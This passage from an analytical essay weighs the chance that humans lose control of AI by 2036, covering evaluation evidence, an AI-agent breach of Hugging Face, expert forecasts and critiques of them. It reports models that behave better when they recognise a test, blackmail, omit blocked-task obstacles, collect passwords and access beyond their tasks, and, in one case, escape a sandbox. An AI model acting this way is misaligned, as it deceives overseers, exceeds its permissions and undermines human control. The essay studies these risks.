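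Suppose a model resorts to blackmail 6.5% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 55.1% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured blackmail rate is about 11% (0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55.1%). If a later version with the same two rates recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate falls by more than a third, to about 7%, even though the model is just as likely to blackmail when it thinks the situation is real.

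Researchers can partly correct for a model's ability to recognise tests. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. It still behaved better than some older models, but the increase suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested.

OpenAI's November 2026 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The system card, a safety report OpenAI published with the models, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing it was in a test. The improvement could therefore be real, or the model could have recognised more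 of the simulations.

In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Awareness of being tested can't easily explain this, since it should make a model look better. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product greatly reduce the fault. It may still be more serious than it sounds, because the July incident began with agents that could not do their tasks as intended and kept looking for another way. OpenAI had said in August that it was training models to stop or ask for help in such cases, so the tests showed a poor result on a problem it had set out to fix.

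### Two ways to read the evidence

Some researchers see all this as an early form of the behaviour that would cause people to lose control. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), says that the agents did exactly what people worried about AI had predicted, gathering access and skills useful for almost any goal and cooperating without being told to. A correct prediction like that counts in favour of the theory behind it, particularly when the behaviour has appeared at more than one company. In *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, Metz describes how a researcher urged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a secure test computer and send a message. It did so, then went further and gained broad access to the internet.

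On the other reading, these faults come from badly specified tasks. OpenAI told its models to hack, gave them problems they could not solve, let some of them run for days and turned off the usual safeguards. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* concludes that the safeguards failed and that rogue agents are not on the verge of taking over. Researchers also find many of these faults because they look for them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who takes the long-term danger very seriously, considers the risk from current models low. OpenAI's best evidence for this reading is that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software can cut a model's tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold.

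The second reading explains well why the agents attacked Hugging Face that week, but it explains the spreadsheet task less well, since that task had nothing to do with hacking. Nor did anyone set out to find the July attack, which continued until Hugging Face and OpenAI noticed intruders. Badly specified tasks will also continue. People constantly give each other incomplete or impossible instructions and rely on each other not to commit crimes as a result. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough with this many agents, because a single agent found the passwords and the reduction would still have left seven of the 700 attackers.

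The evidence is therefore strong that AI systems will sometimes do serious things their developers have forbidden, and this will very probably still be true in 2036. For a takeover, the third premise also requires that they do so in pursuit of a lasting aim, large enough to involve taking control from people, and there is much less evidence for that. Even odds seem a fair guess for this premise, well short of the 84% that each premise needs in the four-step argument.

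### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The outside reviewers were not allowed to investigate the questions that matter most here: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour.

OpenAI could answer some of this by rerunning the July model in a sealed copy of the test. In one version every task would be solvable, and in another the agents could easily report a broken task and get full credit. If the attacks almost disappeared, even among agents that showed no sign of recognising a test, broken tasks would be the main cause. In a third version, OpenAI could truthfully tell agents that they had already passed. Any that kept collecting passwords and access would be pursuing something beyond the score, which would be the clearest sign yet of the wider aim that was missing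 in July.

Figures from ordinary use would also help, because the model is not being tested there. METR has documented dozens of smaller incidents across the major AI companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. Incident counts would need to be published with the number of tasks agents had done, since the total could rise simply because people were using agents more. If serious incidents per million tasks fell over several generations of models, while the tasks grew longer and monitoring stayed at least as thorough, the second reading would look much stronger. As of late summer 2026, companies in the United States were still reporting such incidents voluntarily, so outsiders could not calculate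 that rate.

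## What the forecasts say and how far to trust them

Nobody could calculate the probability that humans lose control of AI by 2036, even from a complete log of incidents, because nothing like that has ever happened. The percentages people quote are personal judgements, and they refer to different events over different periods.

### Estimates from individuals

Christiano's estimates come closest to the ten-year claim. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He called these estimates "all-things-considered", so they should already allow for the chance that companies or governments slow down. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and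 turn out safe, so his warning is more surprising than the same estimates would be from Yudkowsky.

| Person | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | 4%; 15% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | About 10 years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None given | About 50% |
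| Tegmark | Loss of control, if nothing restrains the race | "Next few decades" | "Way above 50%" |
| Musk | "Doom", undefined | None given | About 20% |
| Musk | Humans no longer in control | 10 years | Likely (no number) |

Only Tegmark and Musk think loss of control is more likely than not, and Tegmark told CBS News that he was assuming "a completely unfettered race" to build billions of superintelligent robots. Hubinger's figure, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), is for extinction. He presumably thinks loss of control is more likely than that, since AI could take control and leave people alive. The same applies to Irving's 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), but he sets no date, so his estimate can't be converted into a figure for 2036.

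Musk's two answers are consistent only if he expects most losses of control to turn out tolerably. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, which reports his 20% estimate, points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or loss of control itself.

Hinton was agreeing with a number a BBC interviewer had suggested. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%, but also that nobody knows how to estimate it sensibly. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* reports that a month later he gave 10–20% for the next few decades. Taken literally, the two answers would put at least half of the danger in the first ten years, but he probably doesn't mean either number that precisely. He first gave a figure of about 10% in 2023, and has since come to see the danger as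 much closer. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) quotes him as saying that he once thought it was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less.

### Estimates from groups

Larger groups mostly give lower numbers. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. The experts answered for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median answers:

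| Progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If the risk in the rapid scenario rises evenly between 2030 and 2050, it reaches about 2% by the end of 2036. The scenario roughly assumes that the first premise of the ten-year claim comes true six years early, and the median expert still thought a catastrophe on this scale unlikely. But the question leaves out any loss of control that doesn't kill hundreds of millions of people. The panel thought smaller disasters much more likely, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035.

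AI Impacts asked a broader question of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. It asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with no time limit. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer was 10% in December 2024, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was about 18%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

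### Surveys of when AGI will arrive

The same survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for even odds has moved steadily closer:

| Year of survey | Median date |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the last of these results only in September 2026, so the results don't reflect what the researchers learned from nearly two years of rapid progress. Other methods give earlier dates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. They add that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. They also disclose that language models wrote most of the review's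 first draft.

None of these dates is very firm. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the median answer was 2098, which is 56 years later than the date for every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two answers should be close together, and AI Impacts doesn't know why they aren't. The wording of the question affected the answers about three times as much as eight years of progress in AI did. These surveys show that many researchers consider human-level AI possible by 2036, but they are a poor guide to how likely it is.

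### Why the groups disagree

Some of the disagreement between forecasts comes from different definitions of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. These forecasts look far gloomier than those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel partly because they count a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. The panel's threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people.

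Different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The panel's median implies about a 2% chance of a much smaller catastrophe by 2036, even if AI progresses rapidly, so the two estimates differ by a factor of at least five.

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of about 50% among people who had chosen to attend a discussion at Harvard, surveyed before it began. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in 2023 on a nearly identical question, although the Harvard version added the word "unimpeded" and was asked more than two years later. People who think AI is dangerous are also more likely to work on its safety and to talk about it in public. The non-profit Palisade Research acknowledges that this applies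 to its interviews with current and former staff of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented.

The AI Impacts survey has the opposite problem, because it probably includes too few researchers from frontier companies. Only 10% of those invited replied, and these companies now publish less in the venues the survey draws on. Their researchers have seen unreleased models and private data, so there is good reason to listen to them about how fast AI is improving. That access is less helpful for judging whether people could stop a misaligned system, since nobody has observed that. Inside knowledge does not produce agreement either. Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training who work in the same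 organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

People inside one community, whether worried or sceptical, also share assumptions, so ten researchers who all say 10% have not made ten independent estimates. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records on ordinary questions, gave 0.12%. But when the question covered the next thousand years and included major falls in population or well-being, the groups' medians were 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed, and the sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly.

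More discussion may not resolve the disagreement. The institute's 2022 tournament put 80 superforecasters and 89 experts through four stages of forecasting and debate, with prizes for accuracy. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups' forecasts did not converge on most of the risks.

### Extending Christiano's estimate to ten years

If Christiano's 15% over three years reflected a constant rate of risk, the chance of avoiding a loss of control for ten years would be

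0.85^(10/3) ≈ 0.58,

which leaves a 42% chance of losing control. That is close to even odds but still short of "probably".

The annual risk is unlikely to be constant, and Christiano's numbers imply that it rises. He gives 4% for the first year, so the next two must average nearly 6% each to reach 15% over three years. He also thinks much of the risk comes after that. Two months after giving these numbers, he had raised his odds of a sustained acceleration in AI progress, which would presumably raise his risk estimates too.

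Other considerations suggest a lower ten-year risk. If the danger is greatest while companies are automating AI research, people who got through that period with well-aligned AI would be much safer afterwards. A serious accident might also lead governments to act. Uncertainty about the rate lowers the ten-year risk too. For example, if there is an even chance that alignment is easy and the risk is zero, and otherwise the risk is 30% every three years, the three-year risk is still 15% but the ten-year risk is only 35%. This is because each safe year makes it more likely that alignment is easy. Anything from about 25% to 60% over ten years seems compatible with what Christiano has said, so his estimate neither supports the ten-year claim nor rules it out.

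### Multiplying the premises

Another way to get a number is to estimate the four premises of the takeover argument separately and multiply them. The two sets below are invented, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true:

| Premise, by 2036 | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people in the abilities that give power | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| That lead lets AI prevail | 0.8 | 0.3 |
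| AI acts against human wishes | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Nobody prevents this in time | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **All four** | **27%** | **0.45%** |

The two results differ by a factor of 60, although no two estimates of the same premise differ by much more than a factor of five. Both people could be reasonable about every step. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method in a well-known report and estimated a final probability above 10%, but *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* notes that reviewers who used the same model reached different probabilities.

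The method also tends to give answers that are too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won. A candidate who survives the first few stages is stronger than expected, so he should have better odds in the later ones. Similarly, if AI had outclassed people and was acting against them, the chance of anyone stopping it would probably be lower than it looks today.

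Splitting an argument into more steps also lowers the final estimate, because few people like to give any step a probability as high as 98%. Someone who assigns 80% to each of four premises gets 41%. If they split each premise in two and again assign 80% to each part, they get 17% without having learned anything.

A reader who can't decide between the worried and the sceptical columns can make a less obvious mistake when averaging them. Averaging the two final answers gives 14%, but averaging each row first and then multiplying gives only 6%. The first method is right if one of the two people basically understands AI and the other doesn't, because errors in different rows then tend to occur together.

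Gradual disempowerment needs a separate calculation that leaves out the second premise. Suppose the worried person gives 80% to AI being good and cheap enough to replace people in most important decisions by 2036, 30% to institutions letting it do so by then, and 40% to the handover becoming irreversible before any takeover happens. Multiplying these gives about 10%. This counts only handovers that no takeover interrupts, so the worried person can add it to the 27% to get about 36%. The sceptic might give 30%, 5% and 30%. Adding the result doubles the sceptic's original figure but leaves it under 1%.

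### How earlier predictions turned out

Predictions of human-level AI have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Two years later another founder, Marvin Minsky, expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Even earlier, the historian Henry Adams concluded from the growth of coal output that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses his forecast to argue that such predictions depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about how history works.

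In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years in the future, whatever year they were made, and the experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. A date that far away is close enough to excite people but too distant to be proved wrong soon. The median forecast in the latest AI Impacts survey falls in the same range, at 18 years from when the researchers gave it.

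Musk has given nearer dates, and several have passed. In 2014 he saw a risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most. In 2020 he said AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. When The Economist interviewed him in July 2026, he put the second milestone about five years away, around 2031. His date had slipped by about two years in 28 months, so it was almost as far away as before.

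Recent forecasts of how AI would do on particular tests have often been too low. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI only about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it about 9%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to take the superforecasters' very low estimates of AI risk less seriously. Sarma and colleagues also describe a 2025 panel in which a quarter of experts gave AI a 30% chance or less of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The computer-checked proof by Claude and Alpöge settled one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

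Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress, even on benchmarks. Cotra's predictions for 2025 were slightly too high on benchmark scores, though they were much too low on AI companies' revenue, and she then badly underestimated progress in early 2026.

Forecasters can make both errors at once, because AI often passes a test long before it can do the work the test was meant to represent. Anyone who has underestimated benchmark scores should therefore expect AI to improve faster, but should bring forward their date for losing control by less than their dates for reaching those scores.

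### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* made predictions specific enough to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, the group had raised its estimate to roughly 70–90%. It calculated that if progress continued at 75% of the predicted pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, only months later than in the scenario.

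This is a good result for such a detailed forecast, and much better than most sceptics expected in April 2025. But the authors graded their own predictions and dropped some older ones between the two gradings, so the rise from 65% doesn't necessarily mean progress sped up. They also admit they were clearly wrong to expect that the public would pay much more attention to AI, at least on the measure they had chosen, and that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026.

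The bigger limitation is that the story's most disputed events come after mid-2026. Up to then, it mainly describes better agents, more spending and AI that helps with coding. A forecaster could get all of that right and still be wrong about superintelligence or Agent-4's betrayal. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, has the same limitation. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four were still open or too early to grade.

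### Whether the numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that these estimates are speculation expressed as numbers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters and tracking orbits. AI has no comparable record of past cases and no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk, so forecasters rely on intuition, and success with everyday questions doesn't show that anyone's intuition is reliable here. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that AI risk depends on what people do. Forecasters tend to imagine that AI becomes more capable while safety doesn't improve, although companies make their products more controllable as a normal part of development.

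They are right that nobody has special knowledge of the probability, and waiting won't reveal much about who was right. Suppose people are still in control in September 2029. Christiano gave that outcome 85%, and a sceptic who put the three-year risk at 1% would have given it 99%, so the result would favour the sceptic by less than 1.2 to one. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few settled forecasts to show whose probabilities deserve trust. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* adds that forecasts become almost useless for policy beyond about five years, and the claim here covers ten.

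Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, is blunter. In September he said "Enough predictions" and called the warnings hurtful (Scribner, *Enough predictions*, 2026). 凤凰网's *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026) describes him bringing up Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists and objecting that no rigorous research supports the 10%. That objection is fair, and Hinton largely concedes it. But Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* reports that Huang puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0%, which is also a prediction and requires much more confidence than Hinton's. In Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), Hinton replies that nobody could know this and that Nvidia gains from rapid AI development. People who give warnings have had their motives questioned too. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*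 reports that some people dismissed Hubinger's warning as marketing before Anthropic's share offering.

Hinton told The Guardian that he gives a number to show that the risk is serious, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. His point is that people have to act on some estimate, even if they never write it down. A government that lets companies build superintelligence as fast as they can acts as if the risk were small, and it has no better evidence for a low estimate than Hinton has for 10%.

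A rough estimate is enough for many decisions. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing technology within a decade that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. One of Hanania's readers thinks that 2% and 17% call for very similar policies. That seems right for outside audits or better monitoring, which are cheap compared with the possible loss. But the difference could matter a great deal for a ten-year worldwide halt, which would delay medical treatments and might be impossible to enforce. No existing method can reliably distinguish a 2% risk from a 17% risk.

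Low forecasts also don't justify inaction. Another of Hanania's readers points out that some optimists may expect governments to step in, in which case their low numbers depend on the regulation that others use those numbers to oppose. Sarma and colleagues would therefore have forecasters estimate the risk under particular policies. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has come closest to doing this, with a median risk by 2100 of 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. That difference is more useful to a government than a single estimate, although a slowdown imposed by governments might not reduce the risk as much as one caused by technical difficulty.
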